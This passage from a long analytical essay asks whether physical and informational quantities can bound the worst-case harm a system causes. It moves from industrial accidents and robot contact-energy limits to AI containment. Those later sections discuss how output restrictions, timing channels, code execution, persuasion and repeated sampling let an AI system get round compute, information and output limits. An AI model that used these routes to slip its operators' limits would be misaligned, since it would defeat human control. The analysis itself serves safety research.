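Operators can face the same difficulty with a building they already run. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent US agency that reviews DOE's nuclear weapons sites, sent the Secretary of Energy a staff report that mentions two such cases (Summers, 2021). One was a liquid waste facility at Hanford in Washington State, and the other was a former treatment plant for radioactive liquid waste at Los Alamos. Both had been rated below the lowest hazard category, but new information cast doubt on those ratings. DOE's standard had no clear procedure for such cases, which delayed a resolution.

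A measurement is also of little use if the amount can later rise unnoticed. Even for accidents in which no control works, DOE lets operators assume that the building holds no more material than its limit allows, but they must protect that limit with a formal safety requirement. DOE does not let them make the same assumption about the building's limits on flammable material.

### A known ceiling on the harm per unit

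On December 11, 2005, gasoline overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Initial Report* concluded that vapor from the spill had probably fueled the main explosion. There was little wind to disperse the vapor. According to FABIG, an industry group that studies fires and explosions, the cloud covered about 120,000 square meters and was at least two meters deep over most of that area. The explosion damaged homes and businesses around the depot, and 23 large fuel tanks caught fire, but nobody died.

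Taveau (2011), in *The Buncefield Explosion*, points out that common hazard assessment methods would have predicted a pressure of only 5 kilopascals (kPa) above normal. That is less than the 1 psi (6.9 kPa) at which EPA's worst-case distance ends. The damage indicated 200 kPa, 40 times the prediction. FABIG reports that the pressure was generally above 200 kPa throughout the cloud, over car parks and open grass as well as among the tanks.

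According to the engineering consultancy GL Noble Denton (2011), specialists normally considered closely packed pipework a precondition for a vapor cloud explosion, but Buncefield had little of it. In the open, a flame usually moves slowly enough for the hot gas to expand without much resistance. Pipes and other equipment stir the gas, which speeds up the flame and raises the pressure.

An official advisory group tried to explain the explosion as a deflagration (a flame that travels slower than sound), a detonation (burning driven faster than sound by a shock wave), or a combination of the two. The Health and Safety Executive's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1* says the group could not find a single scenario that accounted for all the evidence in the time available. The group's chairman called the violence "largely unexplained" in a note to the investigation board's *Explosion Mechanism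 Advisory Group report*. Industry and the experts at first thought the event was unprecedented, but it soon emerged that large clouds of gasoline vapor had caused incidents elsewhere.

A later joint industry project, summarized by SCI (2014), a British engineering institute, found a likely explanation. A spark in the pump house started an ordinary flame, which turned into a detonation as it passed through dense vegetation beside the site. Thomas (2018), in *Buncefield*, later proposed a different mechanism for some of the local damage.

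None of these explanations needs more energy than the vapor contained. A cloud of 240,000 cubic meters, with fuel and air in ideal proportions, releases roughly 840 million kJ whether it burns slowly or detonates. An engineer could have calculated that total correctly and still been wrong about the pressure by a factor of 40, because the conversion from fuel to pressure was based on other explosions. To get a reliable upper limit, the engineer would have had to assume that the whole cloud detonated and accept much larger safety distances.

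### An argument that held: igniting the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that a nuclear bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. In 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the case against this. In their summary, they wrote that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", however hot the air becomes. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints much of that summary.

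The three physicists compared how fast reactions between nitrogen nuclei would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. A reaction can spread only if the heating is faster than the loss. The total energy in the atmosphere would not have been a useful limit, because the bomb would only have been the trigger, and the nitrogen could release far more nuclear energy than any bomb.

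The heating rate for each nitrogen nucleus is

*G* = ½ × *N* × σ × *v* × *Q*

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimeter, σ is the cross section, *v* is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* is the energy from one reaction. The factor of ½ avoids counting each collision twice. Nuclear physicists measure energy in millions of electronvolts (MeV), and often give temperatures in the same unit. At 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees Celsius, *v* is roughly 19,000 kilometers per second. With *N* at 4 × 10¹⁹, σ at 2 barns and *Q* at 17.7 MeV, the heating rate comes to about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

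The nuclei lose energy to the electrons around them, which radiate it away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. At a temperature of around 10 MeV, where the margin was smallest, the loss was still about 1.6 times the gain.

A factor of 1.6 is a narrow margin when life on Earth is at stake, but the physicists had deliberately exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that every collision close enough for the nuclei to touch would cause a reaction. They also assumed that every reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic of the likely ones, and that all of this energy would stay where it was released. They considered other fuels too, but oxygen and the rare gases yield comparatively little energy. An explosion over the ocean could fill the air with steam, whose hydrogen can react with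 nitrogen, but they concluded that this would not add significantly to the heating.

They then considered whether a bomb could heat enough air. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 meters to keep the reaction products from escaping. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kg of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and they estimated that at most 1 percent would. Electrons in a region that large would also lose energy in collisions with light, a loss that the factor of 1.6 did not include.

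The argument did not depend on predicting the yield of a particular bomb. Castle Bravo released twice the expected energy eight years later, but this was still less than a thousandth of the energy needed to heat that much air to 10 MeV. No test has come near the conditions in which the margin was as small as 1.6, so the absence of a fire in the atmosphere is only weak evidence for that figure. The calculation and its cautious assumptions are better evidence.

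Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not exclude some more complicated form of burning, and they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Their argument limited only the spread of the reaction, so bounding those other harms would have required separate arguments.

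### Limits that depend on convention

Regulators rarely have an argument of this kind for every site, so they use conventions where they lack one, such as EPA's 10 percent figure for vapor explosions. EPA concedes that a company can fully follow such rules and still have an accident larger than its official worst case.

DOE's plutonium thresholds have caused an open dispute. When the safety board's staff reviewed them in 2020, DOE let its contractors decide a building's hazard category using a 1992 standard, a 2018 standard, or a directive from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Under the 2018 standard, a building reaches Category 2 at 67.6 curies of plutonium-239, the 1,090 grams given earlier. NNSA's directive sets the threshold at 162 curies, or about 2,600 grams. Under the directive, a building could therefore hold 2.4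 times as much plutonium and remain in the less demanding Category 3.

The difference comes from assumptions about the chemical form of an inhaled radioactive substance, which affects how fast the body absorbs it and therefore the dose. The two standards assume the form that gives the highest dose, while NNSA assumes a default meant for cases in which nobody knows the form. The staff objected that DOE does know what its buildings contain. Several hold uranium dioxide, for example, which gives a higher dose than the default for uranium. DOE officials replied that contractors use NNSA's thresholds only in the final stage of sorting and can adjust them. The staff answered that the directive explains how to adjust for the fraction of material released but does not mention adjusting for its chemical form. The staff have the better case on this point, because a default meant for unknown forms is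 a poor basis for a limit when the form is known.

The staff also found that DOE had dropped a limit on organ doses from the Category 3 calculation. The text of the 1992 standard mentions only a whole-body dose of 10 rem. But DOE had derived the 1992 thresholds by multiplying older EPA values by 20, and those values also limited the dose to any single organ. The thresholds therefore kept organ doses to 100 rem, although the text did not say so. When DOE recalculated them for the 2018 standard, it followed the text and omitted the organ limit, which raised the thresholds for many substances. For plutonium, the limit on the dose to bone had been stricter than the whole-body limit.

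Summers asked DOE to withdraw NNSA's directive, correct the 2018 standard and check whether the changes had put any buildings in too low a category. Even if the amount of plutonium in a building is known to the gram, the building's hazard category also depends on the choice of organs and chemical forms to include in the standard.

A quantity has to meet all five conditions before it can support a worst-case bound:

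| Condition | What has to be true | Physical case |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The harm cannot occur without the quantity. | Frostbite comes from too little heat. |
| Closure | Nothing inside the boundary creates more of it, and none enters uncounted. | Neutrons turn lithium into tritium. |
| Complete inventory | The count includes everything that could contribute. | Castle Bravo yielded about twice the prediction, and the cause is still unknown. |
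| Measurability | People can measure or limit the amount before the event. | An estimate for lithium-7 rose more than sixfold in four months. |
| Known ceiling | A given amount can do no more than a known maximum of harm. | The pressure at Buncefield was 40 times what common methods would have predicted. |

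## Energy and information as limits on what an AI system can cause

When a learned model controls a robot arm, the arm can hit no harder than its mass and speed allow, whatever the model commands, so energy can still cap the harm from a blow. An AI system that sends messages has no comparable limit, because a message can release energy that other machines and people already hold. There are proven limits on what a controller can do with information, which seems a natural replacement for energy, but they concern how precisely a system can steer events rather than how much harm it can do.

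### The contact energy of a robot arm

Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a specification that limits how hard such a robot may hit or squeeze each part of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the calculation behind these limits and report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot systems, adopted them unchanged.

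The calculation treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass *m*₁, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact, and moves at speed *v*. The body part has an effective mass *m*₂ and is at rest. The spring is the soft tissue, with stiffness *k*. As the tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until they move together, and at that moment the force is greatest. By then, the tissue has absorbed this much of the robot's kinetic energy:

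½ × *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × *v*²

A spring under a force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*). To keep the force below a limit *F*max, the robot must therefore satisfy

½ × *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × *v*² ≤ *F*max²/(2*k*).

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the figures for each body part. For the forearm, the limit is 160 newtons for steady squeezing and twice that for a brief impact, and the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per meter. The tissue may therefore absorb

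320²/(2 × 40,000) = 1.28 joules,

about the energy of a 130-gram apple that has fallen one meter. ISO/TS 15066 gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. By the specification's own estimate, a Franka Emika Panda, a light robot arm, has an effective mass of about 5.5 kg. The combined term *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) is then 1.47 kg, and the highest permitted speed is

*v* = √(2 × 1.28/1.47) ≈ 1.3 meters per second.

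A forearm pressed against a table cannot recoil, so the tissue may have to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy. The lower force limit of 160 newtons then reduces the permitted energy to 0.32 joules and the speed to 0.34 meters per second. ISO/TS 15066 uses this lower limit for squeezing, but its formula assumes that the arm can move away. The formula therefore allows 0.66 meters per second, at which the robot carries 1.2 joules, nearly four times what the trapped forearm can safely absorb. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk. The mistake is in the conversion from energy to force, as it was at Buncefield.

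The harm also depends on the area of contact, since a needle and a foam ball with the same energy affect skin very differently. The specification therefore limits pressure as well as force, and DGUV counts the tool and the workpiece as parts of the robot system. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 volunteers, who reported when pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three in four volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure. Pain normally starts before injury, so the limits leave some margin.

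If a robot cannot detect which body part it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for the worst case, which is usually a trapped face. For the Panda, that limit is about 0.10 meters per second. Zanella and colleagues estimate that a robot able to recognize less sensitive body parts and rule out trapping could move more than ten times as fast. But the higher speed depends on a camera system recognizing people correctly, and EPA does not let companies count this kind of active barrier in a worst case.

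### Energy tanks for learned controllers

The permitted speed does not depend on why the robot moves, so an engineer can enforce an energy limit on a learned controller without knowing how it chooses its movements.

One way to do this is with an energy tank, which is an account that software keeps between the policy and the motors. The engineer sets a starting balance in joules, and every command that does work on the arm draws on it. In the version that *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) describes, the software calculates the power *p* that a command would deliver and multiplies the command by

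γ = the smallest of 1, *P*max/*p* and *E*/(*p* × Δ*t*),

where *P*max is the power limit, *E* the remaining balance and Δ*t* the length of a time step. Suppose that the power limit is 5 watts, the tank holds 0.3 joules and each step lasts 0.01 seconds. If the policy asks for 20 watts, γ is 0.25, so the arm receives 5 watts and the balance falls by 0.05 joules. After six such steps the tank is empty, and the software reduces every further command to zero.

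The software only has to measure the power that passes between the policy and the robot. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (2026) points out that the software needs no access to the policy's internal structure, which makes energy tanks suitable for learned policies.

*ContactRL* (2025) uses a simpler filter for a small UR3e arm with a gripper. The filter corrects any movement proposed by the policy if its kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 joules. It assumes a mass of 0.93 kg, so the arm can move at up to 0.80 meters per second. How well this protects someone depends on where the arm hits. If all 0.30 joules went into a trapped forearm, the force would be about 155 newtons, just within DGUV's limit. The forehead is almost four times as stiff, so the force there would be 300 newtons, more than twice the limit of 130. Protection also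 depends on the assumed mass, because if the arm had an effective mass of 3 kg in some posture, it would carry nearly 1 joule at the same speed.

Researchers can also train a policy to use less energy. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025), a second model learns to predict when the policy is about to use more energy than its tank holds, and the policy learns to avoid those situations. The second model can be wrong, so this training may save energy, but an upper limit has to come from something outside the learned models.

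DGUV applies a similar rule to industrial robots. An installer measuring how hard a robot hits may count a speed or force limit only if it is a designated safety function, with hardware that keeps working after a single fault. Otherwise the installer has to assume the robot's maximum force and speed. An energy tank that was only an ordinary program on the robot's computer would not qualify.

Many robotics papers prove that a controller is passive, which means roughly that it cannot deliver more energy than it had at the start plus what it receives. This is the inequality for a closed boundary again, and any finite amount of starting energy satisfies it. A robot with a million joules in its tank would be passive but not safe because, as Zanella and colleagues note, such a robot could still release a dangerous amount of energy in a short time. The engineer has to keep the stored energy low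 enough for the body part at risk and also limit the power.

Even a good limit on contact energy does not restrict what else the robot can cause with its hand. Pressing a key on a keyboard takes a few thousandths of a joule, far less than any of these limits. If the key starts a furnace or sends a payment, the effects do not depend on the energy of the keypress.

### Triggers and the energy they release

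A data center that draws 946 megawatts uses 3.4 trillion joules an hour, as much energy as 0.8 kilotons of TNT. This limits how much heat the power supply could feed into a fire there in an hour, but not how much harm the data center's outputs could do. Nearly all the electricity becomes waste heat, whether the computers are translating recipes or planning an attack. Sending a command to open a valve at the propane depot described earlier might take less than a joule, but the propane could release more than 200 billion times as much energy if it escaped and caught fire.

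Conservation of energy still holds, because that energy was already in the propane. An analyst could include it by drawing a boundary around both the data center and the depot. But to cover every possible output, the boundary would have to contain every fuel tank, vehicle and weapon that a message could affect, directly or through a person who reads it. Nobody has that inventory, and the total energy would be far too large to be a useful limit.

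In 1842 Julius Robert von Mayer, a German physician and one of the discoverers of the conservation of energy, argued that a cause equals its effect, in the sense that a given amount of motion produces a fixed amount of heat. His 1876 essay "Über Auslösung" ("On triggering"), published in Portuguese as *Sobre a Deflagração* (2023), deals with causes that act as triggers, such as a spark that sets off a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, or the light pressure of a finger that fires a gun. Mayer wrote that in such cases there is no quantitative relation between cause and effect, and that the cause is usually tiny in comparison. He concluded that triggering cannot be counted in units and lies outside mathematics.

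That conclusion goes too far. The powder in a cartridge limits the energy of the shot, and anyone can weigh the powder, but nobody can calculate that limit from the pressure of the finger on the trigger.

Mayer also argued that people pull triggers because they like to get the greatest result from the least effort. He remembered spending free afternoons as a boy working the lever that opened a mill's sluice gate, and he saw the same desire in people who set fires or rolled stones onto railway tracks. He was sure that if people could blow up the planet like a vessel full of dynamite, some would be ready to die doing it. DOE's analysis leaves such people out because it covers only accidents.

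The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had made a similar argument in February 1873, in his *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*. He considered systems with potential energy that they cannot release until they reach a certain configuration. The work needed to bring them there may be vanishingly small and "bears no definite proportion to the energy developed". His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that starts a forest fire and "the little word which sets the world a fighting".

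In an 1879 letter to the scientist Francis Galton, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Letter to Galton*, Maxwell noted that the French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq had found a way to reduce "trigger-work" to zero. The method works only if the system satisfies exact mathematical conditions, which Maxwell expected to be a serious drawback. Still, neither Maxwell nor Boussinesq had grounds for a minimum amount of trigger-work that would apply to every system. Such a minimum might have given an analyst something to count.

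Maxwell called the unstable configurations singular points and believed that they make up no appreciable part of ordinary life. Random disturbances will therefore mostly miss them, but their rarity is less reassuring when something looks for them on purpose. Maxwell himself thought that all great human achievements depend on using such points when they occur. As an example of a defense, he mentioned that chemists working with guncotton, an explosive, looked for a variety that would not explode under the conditions in which people stored it, instead of trying to predict when it would go off.

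The anthropologist Gregory Bateson compared kicking a stone with kicking a dog. The stone moves with energy from the kick, so a physicist who knows the force and the mass can predict roughly how far it will go. The dog responds with energy from its own metabolism and may run away or bite. Bateson also observed that something that does not happen can be a cause, as when an unwritten letter brings an angry reply. The unwritten letter supplies no energy. By the same reasoning, an AI system that monitors patients could contribute to a death by not raising an alarm.

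### Losses caused by faulty logic

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies the safety of software and complex systems, has raised a different objection. She argues that energy models miss losses that come from faulty logic or control. For example, an AI agent that handles a company's invoices could send every payment to the wrong account. Its computers would use about as much electricity as they would to pay the right suppliers, and no energy would be released in a harmful form. Energy therefore fails the necessity condition.

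Leveson's objection is weaker when the harm is a physical injury. Faulty logic can make a robot swing at someone, but it cannot make the arm hit harder than a properly enforced energy limit allows. For such injuries, an engineer can work out the worst case by checking the limiter instead of the software's logic. The objection is strongest when the harm is a loss of money, privacy or a service people depend on.

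Some researchers have tried to connect intelligence to physics more directly. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the useful work that a system achieves for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. Fagan explicitly allows for triggers, giving the example of a single flipped bit that starts a large automated process. In the simplest form of Fagan's accounting, an agent's effect on its surroundings is

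*W*causal = *W*port − Δ*A*,

where *W*port is the energy that the agent itself supplies and Δ*A* is the change it causes in the potential energy stored around it. A trigger makes Δ*A* a large negative number, so *W*causal is large even if *W*port is close to zero. The equation describes triggers correctly, but to get an upper limit from it an analyst would again need an inventory of everything the agent could set off.

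Physics limits computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. At that minimum, 946 megawatts would be enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁹ bits per second, far more than the few hundred bits that a harmful command may contain.

### How much control a bit of information gives

If a message acts through its content, then perhaps the amount of information could serve as the bounding quantity. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit of this kind. They measured control by the reduction in entropy, which is the uncertainty about a system's state. A system with eight equally likely states has 3 bits of entropy, because it takes three yes-or-no answers to find out which state it is in. Their result is

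Δ*H*closed ≤ Δ*H*open + *I*(*X*;*C*).

- Δ*H*closed is the amount of entropy that a controller removes when it can observe the system before it acts.
- Δ*H*open is the most that a controller could remove without observing anything.
- *I*(*X*;*C*) is the mutual information between the system's state *X* and the controller's state *C*, which is the number of bits that the controller has learned about the system.

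*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* states that each bit of information allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Ten valves that are each equally likely to be open or closed, independently of the others, have an entropy of 10 bits. Suppose a controller can only flip a valve to its other position. If it flips valves blindly, they remain as uncertain as before, and Δ*H*open is zero. If a sensor shows the positions of three valves, the controller can make sure those three are closed, which removes 3 bits and exactly reaches the limit. A sensor that is right only 90 percent of the time provides 0.53 bits per valve, so with three such readings the controller could remove at most about 1.6 bits.

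With a master switch that closes every valve at once, the controller can remove all 10 bits without observing anything. Limiting what an AI system observes therefore does not change the Δ*H*open term, which may already include the worst that the system can do.

The theorem also does not distinguish safe outcomes from harmful ones. Ten closed valves and ten open valves are equally certain states, so a controller removes 10 bits of entropy by reaching either one. If the valves hold back a reservoir, closing them all is safe but opening them all floods the valley. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions. An analyst would still need to choose one that represents the harm correctly.

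### What a password can unlock

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked a related question in the online forum post *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* Wentworth conjectured that observing *N* more bits lets a system perform at most *N* more bits of optimization, a measure of how precisely it can steer the outcome.

To define bits of optimization exactly, Wentworth imagined a system that receives a random goal *G*, observes something *O* and then takes an action that may depend on both. The number of bits is the greatest possible mutual information between the goal and the outcome, which is the most someone could learn about the goal by looking only at the outcome.

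The conjecture holds in a simple case where the action and the observation are each 0 or 1, and the outcome is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The observed value is random, so a system that cannot see it has no influence on the outcome. Seeing it lets the system choose the outcome, so one observed bit provides one bit of optimization.

A password refutes the conjecture. Suppose that a system can set a million bits of the outcome however it likes, but only if its action includes the correct 50-bit password. Otherwise every bit of the outcome is 0. A system that guesses has a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰, so on average it controls about

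1,000,000/2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000000001 bits.

A system that has seen the 50-bit password controls a million bits. Seeing the password multiplied its control by about 2⁵⁰, equivalent to doubling it for each bit observed. Wentworth suggested that doubling might be roughly the most that one observed bit can do. He credited the commenter Yair Halberstadt with ideas that led to this example.

The example does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which is about removing uncertainty. Without the password, the outcome is almost certain to be all zeros, so there is hardly any uncertainty to remove. The password lets the system choose among 2^1,000,000 outcomes. For assessing harm, that range of choice usually matters more than how certain the outcome is.

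The pseudonymous writer dr_s set out to disprove this answer in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023). Wentworth's lock discards a message if the password is wrong, but the laws of physics, as far as anyone knows, do not destroy information. So dr_s built a model world, a string of bits in which every operation can be reversed, and looked for a lock that would work there. After finding one that compares two bits and, if they are equal, swaps two others, dr_s agreed that there is no limit on what one observed bit can unlock, even in a reversible world.

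However, the world must already contain the lock. One commenter argued that most of the optimization went into making the switch, and that whoever flips it only chooses between two prepared outcomes. Another argued that a thief who steals a game account also needs to know how the game works, and that this knowledge should count too. In the model world, a full list of the rules always contains more bits than the optimization it makes possible, but regular rules can be compressed. With a string of about a million bits and a lock that swaps a thousand of them, the full list takes 80,000 bits, while a short description of the same lock takes 90.

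The objections fairly describe where the control comes from, but they do little to help someone who needs a limit on an AI system. People have already built banks, power stations and online accounts to respond to short commands, so that their owners can run them with little effort. A language model also learns a great deal about how such systems work during training. An analyst who counts only the bits the model observes while running therefore leaves out most of the relevant information.

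### A few bits of output

Some proposals for containing a powerful AI limit its output rather than its input. The system might answer only yes or no, or choose one item from a short list. With *n* bits of output, it can select among 2^*n* messages, which means two messages with 1 bit, 1,024 with 10 bits and about a million with 20.

Such a limit caps the number of possible messages, but not the effect of the worst one. If a general asks whether to launch a missile and acts on the reply, one bit is enough to start a war. The most that can be said is that the harm from one reply is no greater than

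the maximum of *h*(1), *h*(2), …, *h*(2^*n*),

where *h*(*i*) is the most harm that could follow from message *i*. Adding a bit doubles the length of this list. The maximum may not change at all, or it may jump, depending on what people or machines do in response to the new messages.

A short list of possible replies is useful in practice because people can check every item. With 3 bits there are eight possible replies, and an operator can decide in advance what each one will trigger. If the worst of the eight is acceptable, the operator has an upper limit on what the reply can cause, whatever the AI system's goals or capability. The limit comes from the operator's control over the consequences, and the small number of bits only makes the checking feasible. Nobody could check every possible reply of even ten tokens, which carries about 156 bits with the vocabulary considered earlier.

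Operators also have to count all the output. A system that sends 8 bits a day sends 2,920 in a year, and several replies together may have an effect that no single reply could. If the system can choose when to answer, the timing carries information too. If a clock can distinguish a thousand delays, the timing adds about 10 bits to each reply, more than three times the 3 bits carried by a choice among eight answers.

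Information is a much better bounding quantity than energy for the theft of secret data. If a file contains a billion bits that a thief could not predict or find elsewhere, a connection that has carried only a million bits cannot have delivered all of it. This holds for any method of theft, provided the count includes every channel. Limiting the data sent out therefore protects the bulk of the file, but not a short secret inside it. A 128-bit encryption key takes up as much space as 16 letters of ordinary text, and it is all that someone with the encrypted file needs to read it.

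## Inference compute and context length as limits

An operator can count the information that enters and leaves an AI system and the work the system does to process it. A language model performs a known amount of arithmetic for every token, and no software can make a chip run faster than its design allows. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual estimate that a model with *N* parameters (adjustable numbers) uses about 2*N* operations per token, plus a term that grows with the length of the context. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured this on a small Llama model with about 3.2 billion parameters. The model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token input, or about 6.4 billion per token, whether the input was a question about renewable energy or an algebra problem.

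A limit on operations is most convincing when a harmful task needs a huge calculation. Suppose someone wants to read a file encrypted with a 128-bit key and knows no better method than trying keys one by one. There are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A system limited to 10²⁶ operations can test at most 10²⁶ of them, so its chance of finding the right one is less than one in three trillion. This holds however capable the system is, as long as it has to search. But a system that talks a careless employee into revealing the key needs hardly any computation, so the limit doesn't block every way of reading the file.

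Benchmark results suggest a softer limit. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the scores of many models with the number of tokens they used. In every half-year period, scores rose with token count and then leveled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token count. To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of that training needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match a score, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

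Using 14 times as many tokens would be expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day, but for someone who wants one dangerous answer it would be far cheaper than training a better model. The curves also average the best runs at each level of token use rather than following a single model as its budget grows, so they are weak evidence about where any one model would stop improving.

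### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit of simple gates can solve without becoming deeper as the input gets longer.

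Given five cups in a row and a long list of swaps, a person can find the final order by updating it after each swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately must follow the whole list within a fixed number of layers, and beyond some length it can no longer be right every time. (The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a related class, which most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote.) Under similar assumptions, a single pass cannot always tell whether a route exists between two points in a large network of one-way streets.

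The restriction weakens if the model may write intermediate tokens before it answers, a method known as chain of thought. It can then write down the order of the cups after each swap and read that note at the next step. For an input of length *n* and *t* intermediate tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*).

The middle term is the set of problems that transformers can solve with *t* intermediate tokens. The left term is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t* steps, and transformers with this many tokens can solve all of them. The right term is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve with about *t* + log *n* cells of memory, and transformers with this many tokens can't solve any problem outside it.

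If the number of extra tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add little to what a transformer can compute. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can follow the cups, or any other system with a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of the input length.

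The left-hand side of the formula implies that a suitable transformer exists, but training might not produce it. A safety engineer would rely on the upper limits, which apply to every transformer that fits the mathematical definition. An operator could enforce the strictest limit by restricting the model's output to a single token. But one token is enough to approve a fraudulent payment, and that decision may not require a long chain of reasoning.

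### The argument that hard tasks are out of reach

Sikka and Sikka draw a much broader conclusion from the operation count, arguing that a transformer cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs. For an input of *N* tokens, they take that number to be on the order of *N*² × *d*, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Their theorem covers tasks whose operations grow as *n*³ or faster, where *n* is the size of the task and is smaller than *N*. It relies on a 1965 result by Hartmanis and Stearns, who proved that computers with more time can solve problems that computers with less time cannot.

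They extend the argument to agents that check each other's work. Confirming by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 6 × 10¹⁶ others, so a second agent could not verify the first one's answer. They write that this threshold is, in a sense, a bound on a model's intelligence. If they were right, an operator could work out in advance which tasks were beyond a system.

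The argument is sound in one respect, since no system can finish a calculation in fewer steps than it requires. But a growth rate is weak evidence about whether a system can do tasks of ordinary size. In the 17-token example, *n* is less than 17, so *n*³ is below 4,913, while the model performs 109 billion operations. The comparison therefore rules out no task of that size that takes about *n*³ operations.

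A model can also perform more operations by writing more tokens. Sikka and Sikka give multiplying large matrices as an example of a task that a model cannot do, but matrix multiplication is in P, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model can solve problems in P with a long enough chain of thought. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome the limit. They argue that each step still has the same restricted complexity, and that the budget for reasoning tokens is far too small for many tasks. The first reason fails because many small steps can add up to a large calculation. The second is often correct, but whoever set the budget could raise it. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one.

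Running code raises the limit further. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes about a billion multiplications, but a model can request them all with a line or two of code. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, point out that a system able to run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever model it contains, meaning that it can compute anything any computer can, given enough time and memory. An operator who wants to limit computation therefore has to count the work of every program the model starts.

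### Repeated tries

Suppose that a model succeeds at a harmful task once in a thousand tries. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each independent try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 9.5 percent in 100 tries, 63 percent in 1,000 and 99.3 percent in 5,000. The user also needs a reliable way to tell successes from failures. Computer systems often provide this automatically. For example, a login attempt shows whether a stolen password works.

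If each try costs $10 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a success costs $10,000 on average. A budget of $100 pays for ten tries and a 1 percent chance of success. The smaller budget makes the harm less likely but no smaller, because a break-in on the first try gives the same access to the account as one on the five-thousandth. EPA does not let a chemical company leave a release out of its worst-case analysis because it is improbable. By that standard, a budget of one try has the same worst case as a budget of 5,000.

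METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes results for the programming system AlphaCode, which solved almost none of its problems in one try, more than 15 percent with 1,000 tries and more than 30 percent with a million. If every problem had been equally hard, solving 15 percent after 1,000 tries would imply a chance of success per try, *p*, of about 0.00016, and a million tries would have solved nearly everything. So the problems must have differed enormously in difficulty, and for most of them *p* was around one in a million or less.

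Repeated tries don't help when a model has no chance of completing a task, but testers can't easily distinguish such a task from one where the chance is small. If each try has a 0.05 percent chance of success, there is a 61 percent chance that 1,000 tries will all fail.

Without an automatic checker, repeated sampling soon stops helping. METR cites experiments in which majority votes and scoring models, two common ways to pick the best answer from many, stopped improving after several hundred samples. This is an obstacle for plans whose results appear only months later, but it comes from the task, and an operator cannot create it by limiting compute.

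### Measured gains from larger budgets

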